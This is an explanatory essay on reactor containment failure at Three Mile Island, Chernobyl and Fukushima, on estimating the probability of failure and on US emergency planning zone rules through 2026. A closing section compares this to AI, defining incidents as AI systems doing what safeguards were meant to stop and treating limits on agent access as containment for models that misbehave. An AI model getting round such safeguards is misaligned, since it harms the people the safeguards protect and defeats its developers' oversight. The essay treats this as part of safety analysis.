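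The temperature is less certain than the pressure. *Data Integrity Review of Three Mile Island Unit 2 Hydrogen Burn Data* reports that all 16 temperature sensors in the building read below 200 degrees Fahrenheit (93 Celsius). But damage to nearby organic materials pointed to more than 450 Fahrenheit (about 230 Celsius). The 650 Celsius figure is an average calculated from the pressure. A short fire can end before a sensor warms up, so the pressure charts are probably the better guide, and pressure matters most for the wall.

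At Three Mile Island, about 15 curies of iodine-131 escaped from a core that held tens of millions. Most of the iodine stayed in the water. Several million curies of noble gases also escaped, mainly because a pipe carried reactor water to an auxiliary building, where gas leaked from the equipment. Some radioactive material therefore bypassed an intact containment, so the accident counts as a containment success only if failure is defined as a large release.

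The result also came from a large, strong containment building. The NRC later required nitrogen or igniters in the other types of containment, where a similar fire would be more dangerous.

### Chernobyl: an enclosure sized for two broken tubes

Unit 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was an RBMK, a reactor in which water boils in more than 1,600 pressure tubes running through a stack of graphite. No single pressure-resisting building surrounded it. IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) describes "localized" containments, which enclosed different parts of the reactor and its cooling system and could each withstand only a break inside that enclosure. A 2,000-tonne plate covered the core's enclosure. Pipes led from this enclosure to pools of water below, which condensed steam much as the pool in a Western boiling water reactor does.

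Those pipes were wide enough for the steam from two tubes bursting at once. If more tubes burst, the pressure would lift the cover plate. The tubes were welded to the plate, so lifting it would break all the others. If the enclosure failed, the core would therefore lose whatever cooling it had left.

On 26 April 1986 the operators were running a test at low power, with most of the control rods withdrawn. In that state, more steam in the core meant more power, which made more steam. When the operators tried to shut the reactor down, the graphite sections at the ends of the rods at first increased the reaction in the lower part of the core. Nuclear Engineering International reports estimates that the reactor reached between 140 and 400 times full power. The fuel broke up, and the steam it produced threw the cover plate upward and turned it about 90 degrees. This tore the cooling pipes apart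 and stopped the rods from going in any further.

The surge destroyed the core and its enclosure within seconds, leaving no time for mitigation. For this sequence, the probability of containment failure given core damage was effectively 1. The design limit of two burst tubes was safe only if the reactor stayed stable when a tube burst. The IAEA's advisers doubted that it would, because they thought the failure of one tube near the bottom of the core could have turned enough water to steam to set off a similar surge.

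With its core open to the air, the Chernobyl reactor released about 1,760 petabecquerels of iodine-131, at least half of what it contained, and about 85 petabecquerels of caesium-137, roughly a third. (A petabecquerel is a million billion radioactive decays per second.) A strong containment might have reduced the release, but Western designers do not size their containments for such a power surge. They rely on prevention, choosing cores that lose power when the water boils away. Chernobyl is therefore good evidence of what happens without a containment, but it is little help in estimating how often a real one fails.

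### Fukushima Daiichi: one flood, three reactors

Three reactors were running at Fukushima Daiichi on 11 March 2011, all with the small Mark I containment. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, the reactors shut down, and the emergency generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 13 meters high flooded most of the generators, the panels that distributed power, and the seawater pumps that carried away the plant's heat. Units 1 and 2 also lost their batteries, which cut power to the instruments and lights in their shared control room.

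The evidence that the flood caused the power failures is good, although the plant's owner, TEPCO, has an interest in blaming the wave because earthquake damage would raise questions about its other plants. TEPCO's *Evaluation of the situation of cores and containment vessels of Fukushima Daiichi* (2022) found that emergency power supplies farther along the water's path tended to fail later. The Science Council of Japan (2017) concluded that no leak large enough to matter had occurred at Unit 1, where a commission of Japan's parliament had suspected that the earthquake also broke a small pipe.

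| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core cooling after the flood | None of any use | Nearly three days, without control power | More than a day, on batteries |
| Core damage began | 11 March | 14 March | 13 March |
| Peak containment pressure, as a multiple of design pressure | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Venting | 12 March, after the containment had probably leaked for 11 hours | Probably never | 13 March |
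| Explosion in the reactor building | 12 March | None | 14 March |

Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which cools the reactor without pumps by passing its steam through tanks of water. But its valves needed electricity to open, and the loss of power left them almost completely shut. The Science Council of Japan faulted TEPCO for preparing too little for a long blackout. TEPCO calculated that core damage began at about 18:50, just over three hours after the flood.

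The operators could not see this. When they restored power to a water gauge that evening, it showed water 20 centimeters above the top of the fuel, although by the same calculation the whole core had been uncovered for more than an hour. The gauge compares the water in the reactor with a column of water in a separate pipe. Heat had probably boiled away some of that column, which would have made the reading too high.

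### When and where the containments leaked

By 02:30 on 12 March, the pressure in Unit 1's containment had reached about 107 pounds per square inch, compared with a design pressure of about 62. It then stayed between roughly 90 and 100 for twelve hours, although the accident was still producing steam and other gases. TEPCO infers from this that the containment was leaking, though no instrument recorded the leak. Its model matches the readings if the leak began at about 03:10, and radiation at the main gate began to rise at about 04:00.

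If that time is right, the containment held for a little over eight hours after core damage began, about a third of the 24 hours the NRC expects of newer designs. It also leaked at a pressure well below 148 pounds per square inch, the five-plant study's estimate of the pressure at which Peach Bottom's containment would fail. The leak was most likely at the heated seal in the flange around the containment's lid.

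The vent should have relieved the pressure earlier. On the morning of 12 March operators tried three times to open a vent valve from the control room, hoping that enough compressed air was left in the line to move it, but the pressure did not fall. Workers then connected a portable compressor to a larger valve, and the pressure fell from about 14:30. An hour later hydrogen exploded at the top of the reactor building.

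TEPCO modeled the explosion with different leak points and ignition sources. The damage was most consistent with hydrogen escaping through the lid flange, past the concrete plug above it, and onto the fifth floor. The damage was hard to explain if hydrogen had also leaked onto the fourth floor. Nitrogen had kept the hydrogen from burning inside the containment, but the surrounding building was full of air, so the hydrogen could burn there.

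Unit 2 did better at first because operators started its steam-driven cooling pump at 15:39, two minutes before the last power failed. The pump then ran for nearly three days with nothing controlling it. Seawater that flooded the basement probably also slowed the rise in pressure by cooling the torus from outside.

The pump failed on 14 March and core damage followed that evening. Crews had prepared the vent, but there is no firm evidence that its rupture disk ever burst, and radiation levels near the disk are low. At 07:20 the next morning, the containment pressure was still about 91 pounds per square inch. Most of the staff had temporarily left the site, and when someone took the next reading four hours later, the pressure had fallen to 8 pounds per square inch.

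Unit 2's containment is fairly tight today, so a large hole probably didn't cause the drop in pressure. TEPCO now thinks the pressure fell because gas leaked out while rising water around the torus condensed steam inside. It also estimates that the torus has a hole of about 9 square centimeters near the bottom.

Unit 3's batteries survived the flood, and its crew managed to vent the containment on 13 March. Hydrogen still leaked into the building and exploded the next day, which interrupted the pumping of water into Units 1 and 3. Some of the gas vented from Unit 3 had also flowed through connected ducts into the building of Unit 4, whose reactor held no fuel, and caused an explosion there on 15 March.

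At Unit 1 the molten core probably opened another path out of the containment. Workers found radiation of several hundred millisieverts an hour on the pipes of a closed cooling-water loop that should have been clean. TEPCO's *Estimation of status inside reactor pressure vessels and containment vessels* (2021) gives as the most likely explanation that fuel fell into a drain pit in the containment floor and broke the loop's pipes there. Radioactive material could then travel through the loop to other parts of the plant. The loop had no means of closing automatically when the power failed, so this bypass stayed open.

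### How much escaped

The best estimates of the Fukushima release come from the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR). Its *Levels and effects of radiation exposure due to the accident* gives ranges based on many published studies, most of which estimated the release from measurements in the environment.

| | Iodine-131 | Caesium-137 |
|---|---|---|
| Released to the air at Fukushima, in petabecquerels | 100 to 500 | 6 to 20 |
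| Share of what the three cores held | 2 to 8 percent | 1 to 3 percent |
| Compared with the Chernobyl release | About 10 percent | About 20 percent |

The release was large by any standard, including Finland's. Even so, the three damaged cores released far less than the single one at Chernobyl. UNSCEAR attributes much of the difference to the containments, which kept in most of the radioactive material even though all three leaked. Essentially all of the noble gases escaped, however.

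The health consequences are a worse measure of how well the containments worked, because the wind carried about 80 percent of the release over the Pacific. If the wind had blown inland all week, the same leaks would have done much more harm.

The concrete plugs above the Fukushima containments also retained caesium. Claims Journal's *Newly Found Fukushima Plant Contamination May Delay Cleanup* (2021) reported that investigators had found very heavy caesium contamination on the underside of the plugs above Units 2 and 3. Japan's nuclear regulator estimated tens of petabecquerels at each, more than the whole accident released into the air. That caesium had already left the containment when it stuck to the concrete. Unit 1's plug had less, apparently because it had shifted out of place. The plugs were mainly meant to shield workers from radiation, but they seem to have reduced the release substantially.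 A CCFP that only records whether the containment leaked would not reflect that reduction.

### Four of five, or one of two

It is tempting to turn these accidents into an estimate of the CCFP. Let $c$ be the unknown probability that core damage leads to a large release. A simple method starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value of $c$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely before any evidence comes in. After $n$ cases of core damage, $k$ of them with a large release, the average of the updated distribution is

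$$\hat c=\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

The answer depends on what counts as a case.

| What is counted | Cases | Large releases | Estimate of $c$ | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reactor | 5 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.42 to 0.94 |
| Every reactor with a full containment | 4 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.34 to 0.92 |
| Every accident | 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.25 to 0.90 |
| Every accident at a plant with a full containment | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.86 |

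The first row does not rule out a $c$ of 0.1, because one flood caused three of the five cases and Chernobyl had no containment to fail. If $c$ were 0.1, four or more large releases would have a chance of about 1 in 2,000, but that calculation assumes the five cases were independent.

The last row avoids both mistakes but leaves almost no evidence. The formula gives $1/2$ with no accidents and $2/4$ after one large release in two accidents, so the record has narrowed the range without moving the estimate. An initial expectation of one in ten, held as firmly as if it came from one large release in ten accidents, would rise to $2/12$, or 0.17. Even if $c$ is 0.1, the chance of at least one large release in two accidents is 19 percent, so such a record would not be surprising.

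It would take far too many more accidents to settle the value of $c$ from experience. Showing with 95 percent confidence that $c$ is below 0.1, for example, would take 29 independent core damage accidents in a row without a large release.

The NRC's objective of one in ten applies to a particular new design, averaged over all the ways its core might be damaged, so even a longer record of accidents at other designs would not test it. The Fukushima reactors dated from the 1970s. The five-plant study rated early failure as more likely than not for a containment of their type, but very unlikely for a large dry one like Three Mile Island's. The outcomes of both accidents roughly match those estimates, but averaging them gives a failure rate that describes no existing plant. The new designs with core catchers or passive cooling have never had a core damage accident, so their containments have not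 been tested in one.

### What the record does show about shared causes

The accidents are better evidence about mechanisms than about frequency, because one clear case can show that something is possible but not how often it happens. Fukushima shows that a single event can cut off core cooling, deprive operators of instrument readings and disable the vent. The ACRS had warned of this kind of shared failure in 1980.

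The flood damaged the containments only indirectly. It cut off the electricity and compressed air that people needed to protect them, and the containments leaked hours or days later under heat and pressure from the damaged cores. A containment that could shed its heat without power might have survived the same flood. At Chernobyl, the reactor's power surge itself destroyed the enclosure, so separate power supplies would have made no difference.

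A small difference in equipment kept Units 5 and 6 safe at Fukushima. One generator at Unit 6 was cooled by air instead of seawater and sat above the flood, so operators could use it for both units. Two more water-cooled generators in the basement would have lowered the calculated core damage frequency, but they would not have helped in the accident because the basement flooded.

A simple calculation shows how much shared causes can matter to the CCFP. Suppose that out of every 11 core damage events at a plant, 10 are ordinary faults in which the containment fails 2 percent of the time, and one is a flood or earthquake in which it fails 90 percent of the time. Then

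$$\text{CCFP}=\frac{10\times0.02+1\times0.9}{11}=0.1$$

The plant only just meets the objective, and the shared cause accounts for over four fifths of the containment failures. If analysts underestimate the flood's frequency by a factor of three, the true CCFP is $(0.2+2.7)/13$, or 0.22. Underestimating one natural hazard therefore makes the PRA's estimates of both core damage and containment failure too low.

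Frequencies per reactor also leave out interactions between reactors at the same site. A PRA that models one reactor at a time can account for the flood correctly at each of three units and still omit that all three will need the same crews, pumps and roads in the same week. At Fukushima, an explosion at one unit stopped work at another, so the reactors were not independent even after the flood.

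American regulators had mostly tried to make severe accidents less likely, assuming these were too improbable for the public to need further mitigation. Nourbakhsh's *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions* proposes a different rule for choosing between risk analysis and defense in depth. When the possible harm is great, the NRC would use risk figures to decide what protection to add if the uncertainty is fairly low, and would strengthen defense in depth if the uncertainty is high. Its example is the NRC's decision after Fukushima to require extra mitigation for extreme external events.

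Nourbakhsh also points out that the NRC's test for deciding whether to order safety improvements doesn't work for a measure that improves only the containment, because the test starts from core damage frequency. He would add a criterion for defense in depth and limit the dose from any accident whose release is more frequent than 1 in 1,000,000 per year.

That cutoff works only if the frequency estimate is correct. TEPCO had designed Fukushima Daiichi for a tsunami of about 6 meters. If its analysts had estimated that a 13-meter wave was less frequent than the cutoff, the dose limit would not have applied to the accident that happened.

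## How far a very low accident frequency can be trusted: emergency planning for small reactors

A company calculates that its new reactor has a core damage frequency of 1 in 10 million per year. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the analysts missed a hazard, such as a flood higher than any they modeled, that would damage the core once in 10,000 years. If $f$ is the claimed frequency, $F$ is the frequency with the missed hazard and $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the hazard exists, the expected frequency is

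$$(1-\varepsilon)f+\varepsilon F=0.99\times10^{-7}+0.01\times10^{-4}\approx1.1\times10^{-6}$$

or 1.1 in a million per year, eleven times the company's figure. More protection against the known hazards would barely change it. If engineers made the known accidents ten times rarer, the expected frequency would fall only from 1.1 to 1.01 in a million. To get it down to twice the claimed figure, they would have to reduce the chance of a missed hazard to about 1 in 1,000.

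A containment that fails in one accident in ten would reduce the expected frequency of releases to about 1.1 in 10 million. But if the missed hazard also breaks the containment, or disables the equipment that protects it, as the flood did at Fukushima, the expected frequency of releases is about 1 in a million.

Analysts can also overestimate the frequency of core damage, but overestimates and underestimates do not cancel. A 1 percent chance that core damage is a thousand times rarer than claimed lowers the expected frequency by about 1 percent, while a 1 percent chance that it is a thousand times more common multiplies the expected frequency by eleven.

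Nobody can measure $\varepsilon$, but comparing similar plants gives some evidence of how far calculated frequencies can be wrong. Lochbaum (2000), in *Failing the Grade*, compared the risk studies of similar American plants for the Union of Concerned Scientists. Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri have the same standard design, yet their studies differed by a factor of 10 to 20 on how likely some events were to damage the core. Watts Bar in Tennessee was originally estimated to be about 13 times more likely to have an accident than its sister plant, Sequoyah, but only twice as likely after some recalculation.

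These differences show that the results depend on the analysts as well as the plant. They do not show that the lower figures were wrong, and a factor of 20 is much smaller than the factor of 1,000 in the example. Lochbaum's complaint about assumptions is more relevant to missed hazards. The studies assumed that plants had no design or construction errors, although owners reported hundreds every year.

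Operating experience is little help with a new design, because even a reactor with a hidden hazard would usually run for decades without an accident. Reducing the estimated probability of such a hazard from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would take about 23,000 reactor-years without core damage, roughly what all the world's commercial power reactors have accumulated so far.

Doubt about very low accident frequencies affects emergency planning, the last layer of defense in depth. Companies that build small reactors want to plan for evacuation over a much smaller area than older plants do, or only on their own land. They argue for this partly on the grounds that accidents will be extremely rare.

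### Where the 10-mile zone came from

An emergency planning zone (EPZ) is the area around a plant where authorities plan in advance how to protect the public. The standard American zone has a radius of about 10 miles. Officials plan to evacuate or shelter people there as soon as the plant declares a general emergency, the highest alert level, even if nobody yet knows how large the release will be. A second zone, with a radius of about 50 miles, is for protecting food and water.

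Both distances come from a joint task force of the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Collins, Grimes and Galpin (1978), in *Planning Basis for the Development of State and Local Government Radiological Emergency* *Response Plans*, did not pick a single accident to plan for. They took the range of accidents in the Reactor Safety Study and considered how far from the plant people might need protection. The EPA recommended protective action for a projected dose of 1 to 5 rem. (By the usual estimate, 1 rem adds about 1 in 2,000 to a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer.) The task force settled on 10 miles for these reasons:

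- The accidents that engineers had designed plants to withstand would not cause such doses outside the zone.
- Most core melts would not cause them there either.
- Even the worst core melts would generally not cause immediately life-threatening doses outside the zone.
- Detailed plans for 10 miles would give officials a base from which to extend the response if they had to.

Assuming the core had already melted, the task force calculated that the chance of a dose above the EPA's recommended level was about 70 percent at 2 miles, 40 percent at 5 miles and 30 percent at 10 miles. These are conditional probabilities, like a CCFP, so they stay the same if every kind of core melt becomes ten times rarer. A company that improved only prevention could not use these probabilities to justify a smaller zone.

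The NRC put emergency planning zones into its regulations in 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The same rule allowed it to set zone sizes case by case for gas-cooled reactors and for those producing less than 250 megawatts of heat. Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled plant in Colorado, had a 5-mile zone.

### The industry's proposal for passive reactors

In *Technical Aspects of Advanced Light Water Reactor Emergency Planning* (1993), the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) argued for simpler emergency planning around a new generation of water-cooled plants. EPRI proposed that, in median weather, the dose half a mile from the reactor stay at or below 1 rem for about 24 hours after a severe accident. The containment would have to meet essentially the same 24-hour criterion that the NRC had approved for passive designs in July 1993.

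Two PRA goals supported these criteria: a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year, and a frequency of 1 in 1,000,000 per year for a dose above 1 rem at half a mile. A plant that just met both would exceed 1 rem at that distance in one of every ten core damage accidents. This is the NRC's one-in-ten ratio applied to dose instead of containment failure, and it is much better than the 30 percent at 10 miles in the 1978 analysis. Designers would also have to show that the plant met the NRC's health objective on prompt deaths even if nobody evacuated in the first day.

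EPRI argued that the Reactor Safety Study had overstated both accident frequencies and source terms by a factor of 10 to 100. Considerable research supported the claim about source terms, but the claim about frequencies is weaker once fires and earthquakes are included. In the five-plant study, the estimated frequency of core damage at Peach Bottom from fires and earthquakes was more than 20 times that from faults inside the plant.

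The proposal also depended on ruling out the worst accidents. EPRI tested the containment against core melts at low pressure because other design features were supposed to prevent containment bypass and melts at high pressure. Bypass and high-pressure melts are the accidents most likely to cause life-threatening doses far from the plant, and the task force had included them in 1978.

The NRC staff discussed the proposal with the industry but did not adopt it. Thompson (1997), in *Results of Evaluation of Emergency Planning for Evolutionary and Advanced Reactors*, told the commissioners that a spectrum of accidents was still the right basis for planning. Before giving credit for rarer or slower accidents, the NRC would have to decide how improbable an accident must be before planners can ignore it, and whether more safety in one layer of defense in depth justifies less in another. Federal,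 state and local authorities would also have to accept the change. The industry had not petitioned for a change, so the staff did not spend resources on resolving these issues.

### Drawing the boundary by dose

In November 2023 the NRC adopted a rule, 10 CFR 50.160, that lets some plants calculate the size of their emergency planning zone instead of using the fixed distance. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2023), the voluntary rule covers small modular reactors and reactors without water cooling, but not water-cooled reactors above 1,000 megawatts of heat. The zone is the area where the projected dose exceeds 1 rem over 96 hours and where people need prompt protective measures planned in advance. If that area does not extend past the site boundary, the plant has no offsite zone.

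An applicant first decides which accident sequences from the PRA to include. The rule requires applicants to consider the likelihood of accidents, and some methods drop sequences below a frequency cutoff. The applicant then calculates a source term for each remaining sequence, barrier by barrier, and uses weather data to estimate the dose at various distances.

One assumption can change a source term a great deal. In SECY-93-087, the 1993 paper that Ward forwarded, the NRC's staff reported that their estimates for the less volatile radioactive materials were about ten times EPRI's. EPRI assumed that water would cool the molten core outside the vessel, and the staff did not.

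Frequency cutoffs can matter even more. The table describes a hypothetical small reactor with a site boundary a quarter of a mile from the reactor. The table uses the rough approximation that dose is inversely proportional to distance to the power of 1.5, so quadrupling the distance divides the dose by eight.

| Sequence | Frequency per year | Dose at the site boundary | Distance at which the dose falls to 1 rem |
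|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage, containment leaks slowly | 1 in a million | 0.3 rem | Inside the boundary |
| Core damage, containment fails late | 2 in 10 million | 8 rem | 1 mile |
| Earthquake damages core and containment | 3 in 100 million | 125 rem | 6.25 miles |

For the same reactor and the same accidents, the zone ends at the site boundary if the regulator ignores sequences rarer than 1 in a million. It extends for a mile if the cutoff is 1 in 10 million, and for more than six miles if there is no cutoff. If an analyst using the 1 in 10 million cutoff had underestimated the earthquake's frequency by a factor of four, they would have wrongly excluded it, and the zone would be about five miles too short.

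The same figures are more favorable under the 1978 method. Given core damage, this reactor has a 19 percent chance of exceeding 1 rem at the site boundary and a 2 percent chance just beyond one mile. The task force had accepted 30 percent at 10 miles. A developer could therefore make a good case for a small zone without relying on core damage being rare, but the case would still depend on the mix of accident sequences. If the earthquake happened once in a million years, the chance of exceeding 1 rem given core damage would be 55 percent out to a mile and still 45 percent at 6 miles.

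### Clinch River and NuScale

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, raised the question with the NRC before the 2023 rule existed. In 2016 it applied for an early site permit at Clinch River, near Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Such a permit settles questions about a site before the company has chosen a reactor. TVA asked for exemptions that would allow an emergency planning zone ending either at the site boundary or at a radius of about two miles.

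The NRC granted the permit in December 2019. It accepted the exemptions and TVA's method for calculating a zone, but it did not find that any particular reactor was safe enough to go without one. A later applicant would have to show that the chosen reactor's doses were low enough for one of the two zones.

NuScale Power, which designs plants with several small pressurized water reactors in a shared pool, won approval for its own method in October 2022. The approval did not set a distance either. A plant's owner has to apply the method to the reactors and weather at a particular site. Both methods keep the outline of the 1978 analysis, with a low dose limit for less severe accidents and a separate check for early injuries in the most severe ones.

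TVA later chose the BWRX-300, a boiling water reactor that would produce 870 megawatts of heat. Power Magazine reported that TVA's construction permit application reused the emergency preparedness findings from the early site permit. The ACRS finished its review in June 2026, according to its letter to the NRC's chairman. NRC (2026) announced that the agency had approved construction after a 14-month review and called the plant the country's first small modular reactor.

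The difficult emergency planning decisions usually come with the operating license. The NRC has found that the preliminary plans in earlier construction permits and site permits contained very little, often just an outline with placeholders. TVA may therefore have built much of the plant before it has to justify its final emergency planning zone. Similarly, TerraPower may have built much of its Kemmerer plant before it has to justify the containment.

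### The 2026 proposals

On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed extending the dose-based approach to every reactor, as part of its wider revision of the licensing rules. In the agency's announcement, NRC (2026), Chairman Ho Nieh said the proposal removed "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the proposal itself, includes these changes:

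- Zones would generally extend about 2 to 10 miles.
- Plants authorized to produce less than 300 megawatts of heat could have a zone ending at the site boundary without an extensive analysis.
- Any plant could ask for a case-by-case decision.
- The separate 50-mile zone for food and water would disappear, although plans would still have to describe how to protect them.

An existing plant could also apply for a smaller zone, provided that the state, local and tribal authorities agreed first.

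Clinch River's reactor is too large for the automatic site-boundary zone, so TVA would still need a calculation to justify one.

The NRC cites several decades of accident studies as evidence that the 1978 analysis was too cautious. It also argues that 1 rem was never meant as a limit. In the case-by-case test, a plant can show that it needs no zone if doses stay below 1 rem, but a plant that could exceed 1 rem does not automatically need a zone extending to where the dose falls to that level. Calculated distances for doses below 25 rem can vary by kilometers, which may be more than the radius of the zone.

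This reasoning changes the purpose of the zone. For reactors under 300 megawatts, the NRC relies on studies that suggest a very low risk of acute doses offsite, which are high enough to injure people soon afterward. By the rough rule used above, a release that gives 1 rem at 10 miles would give a dangerous dose of 200 rem only within about 0.3 miles. Planning mainly to prevent acute injury therefore allows a far smaller zone than planning to avoid 1 rem, even for the same accident at the same frequency.

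The NRC compares its proposal with the IAEA's "precautionary action zone", where authorities act before a release. The IAEA recommends a radius of 3 to 5 kilometers for reactors above 1,000 megawatts of heat and 0.5 to 3 kilometers for those between 100 and 1,000. The comparison is fair for immediate evacuation, but the IAEA also recommends a larger zone for urgent protective action, which can extend to about 30 kilometers around a large reactor.

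A related draft guide sets explicit cutoffs for safety assessments, though not for emergency planning. It would treat an event that could start an accident as non-credible if its frequency, after allowing for uncertainty, was below 1 in a million per year. The allowance helps when analysts have identified an event but do not know its frequency well, so it does not help with the missed hazard in the opening example, whose frequency nobody has estimated.

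The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed the draft in its letter of 24 July 2026, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The committee found the general approach viable but questioned the claim that a plant complying with the existing rules automatically has enough defense in depth. Those rules reflect the experience and weaknesses of large water-cooled plants. The committee thought that designs with new coolants and little operating history would need a separate assessment. Emergency planning was not among the five topics the letter covered in detail.

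The same package would let owners use risk figures to justify some changes to a plant without prior NRC approval, if each change raised the core damage frequency by less than 5 in 10 million per year. One such change could make a reactor with a claimed frequency of 1 in 10 million per year almost six times as likely to suffer core damage. The owner would still have to maintain defense in depth and safety margins, but the low frequency that helped justify a small zone might not last for the life of the plant.

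The emergency planning changes were apparently not final by late October. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported on 28 October that the first major reactor rule completed under the president's 2025 executive order covered the use of test data from government reactor programs. A separate proposal, published in the Federal Register (2026) in May, would speed up licensing for microreactors.

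### How much a small inventory can justify

The best argument for a smaller zone is that a small reactor contains less radioactive material. This is true however often accidents happen, and a missed hazard cannot release material that the plant does not have. If dose falls with distance to the power of 1.5, the distance $r$ needed for the same protection depends on the inventory $I$ as follows:

$$r_2=r_1\left(\frac{I_2}{I_1}\right)^{2/3}$$

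Inventory is roughly proportional to power. Taking 10 miles as adequate for a reactor of 3,000 megawatts, and assuming that the same fraction of the inventory escapes in the same way, the equivalent distances are:

| Reactor power (heat) | Equivalent distance |
|---|---|
| 3,000 megawatts | 10 miles |
| 870 megawatts | 4.4 miles |
| 300 megawatts | 2.2 miles |
| 30 megawatts | 0.5 miles |

A reactor's small size alone therefore justifies a much smaller emergency planning zone. At 300 megawatts, it supports a zone of about 2 miles, the lower end of the NRC's proposed range. It does not justify ending the zone at a site boundary a quarter of a mile away, because the dose there would be about 25 times higher than at 2.2 miles. To justify that, the developer has to show that a much smaller fraction of the radioactive material would escape, argue that the accident is too rare to plan for, or persuade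 the regulator to accept higher doses before requiring a zone. For a 30-megawatt microreactor, size alone brings the edge of the zone much closer to the site boundary.

The argument is weaker when a site has several reactors. Ten 300-megawatt reactors together hold about as much radioactive material as one 3,000-megawatt reactor, and an earthquake or flood could damage several of them at once. A zone sized for an accident at one reactor would then be too small. But all ten are unlikely to release their material at the same time and in the same proportion, so treating the site as one large reactor is probably too cautious. The regulator needs an analysis of accidents that involve more than one reactor. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the PRA, which is central to emergency planning under Part 53, should include such accidents.

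Another argument, which does not depend directly on frequency, is that some accidents develop slowly. If a reactor takes a day to heat up enough to release much radioactive material, officials have time to see what is happening and evacuate only the people in danger. Moving people unnecessarily has its own risks. More than 50 patients from hospitals and nursing homes died during or soon after the hurried evacuation around Fukushima Daiichi.

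But the designer has to know that no fast accident is possible. The ACRS pointed out in July that in some microreactor designs, a surge in the nuclear reaction without a shutdown could release energy suddenly and do much more harm than a loss of cooling. The deaths at Fukushima are as much a reason for planning as for smaller zones, since hospitals can move patients more safely if they have already arranged transport and medical care.

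### Giving up the last layer because of the first

The arguments that do depend on frequency are about whether an unlikely accident is worth preparing for. An offsite plan needs warning systems, exercises, and regular cooperation with local governments. These may cost a 100-megawatt plant nearly as much as a 1,000-megawatt one, though it sells a tenth of the electricity. In *Advanced Nuclear Reactors Justify Modernized Emergency Preparedness Requirements* (2019), the U.S. Nuclear Industry Council, ClearPath, and Third Way argued that the NRC should regulate advanced reactors like other industrial facilities with similar risk.

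Suppose an offsite plan costs $2 million a year. The reactor at the start of this section has a claimed release frequency of 1 in 100 million per year, so the plan would have to prevent $200 trillion of harm per release to pay for itself. A 1 percent chance of a missed hazard that also breaks the containment lowers that figure to about $2 trillion, which is still far more than an emergency plan for a small reactor could save. Even if the chance were 10 percent, the plan would have to prevent about $200 billion of harm.

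So doubt about the claimed accident frequency does not justify a full offsite plan on cost alone, unless the doubt is very large or the plan is much cheaper. Defenders of a larger zone must rely on defense in depth, as the ACRS did when it supported separate limits in 1980. On this view, planners prepare for accidents the designers failed to imagine, so they should not use the designers' frequency estimates to decide whether to prepare. If a developer removes the offsite zone because core damage is rare, emergency planning, the last layer of defense, comes to depend on prevention, the first layer, being as good as claimed.

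The NRC replies that the zone is a planning tool, not part of the reactor, and that shrinking it does not end emergency planning. The plant would keep its own emergency plan, and officials could extend protective action beyond the zone's boundary. Modern systems can send warnings to mobile phones over a wide area without sirens. Local governments already prepare for chemical accidents, fires and storms.

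This reply is strong for slow releases that expose people to a few rem, because officials would have time to measure the release and decide what to do. It is weaker for large, fast releases. The 1978 task force counted on detailed planning within 10 miles as the base for a larger response, and a zone that ends at the site boundary provides no such base offsite. The NRC would also not determine whether offsite plans were adequate, because it does that only when the zone extends past the site boundary. Local governments might still be well prepared, but the reactor's license would not depend on it.

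Sizing the zone for an accident in which the plant's protective systems have failed would reduce reliance on the PRA. The NRC has proposed a similar test for choosing sites. It assumes widespread failure of a plant's structures and equipment and gives credit only for the natural chemical and physical properties of the radioactive material. A reactor would qualify for simpler siting rules if the resulting dose at the edge of its exclusion area, the land around the reactor that its owner controls, is below 25 rem.

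For emergency planning, a regulator could set a dose limit of 1 rem and let any reactor that met it have a planning zone that ends at the site boundary. Overlooking a flood or earthquake would then matter much less, because the calculation would already assume the damage. Many microreactors might pass, while larger designs would need some offsite planning even if their calculated accident frequencies were very low. The test would still have to include the sudden power surges that worried the ACRS, which found the draft siting guidance unclear on whether designers must consider them.

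## What AI developers and regulators measure about incidents and their escalation

Nuclear engineers can argue about a CCFP of one in ten because a PRA estimates both core damage frequency and CCFP. AI developers could measure two similar quantities. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system does something its developer meant its safeguards to stop, or someone uses it to do such a thing. The frequency of incidents corresponds to core damage frequency, and the escalation probability, the chance that an incident leads to severe harm, corresponds to CCFP.

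### What three companies promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework for their most capable, or "frontier", models. They test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and apply stronger safeguards if it has them. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework that September. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development.

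Their main commitments divide as follows:

| Commitment | Company | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Train models to refuse harmful requests, and filter the rest | All three | How often incidents happen |
| Protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft | All three | How often incidents happen |
| Find and fix ways around the safeguards | All three | Mostly how often they happen again |
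| Monitor users and close the accounts of those who misuse a model | All three | Both |
| Oversee AI agents and limit what they can reach | OpenAI | Both |
| Tell governments about a serious risk that safeguards do not cover | Google DeepMind | Harm afterwards |
| Publish a risk report every three to six months | Anthropic | Both, in a single judgment |

The commitments focus more on prevention than on mitigation. OpenAI's framework encourages this by tracking a risk only if, among other conditions, the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". Little can be done after such harm occurs. Limiting what an agent can access is the closest equivalent to containment, because the limits can still work when the model misbehaves.

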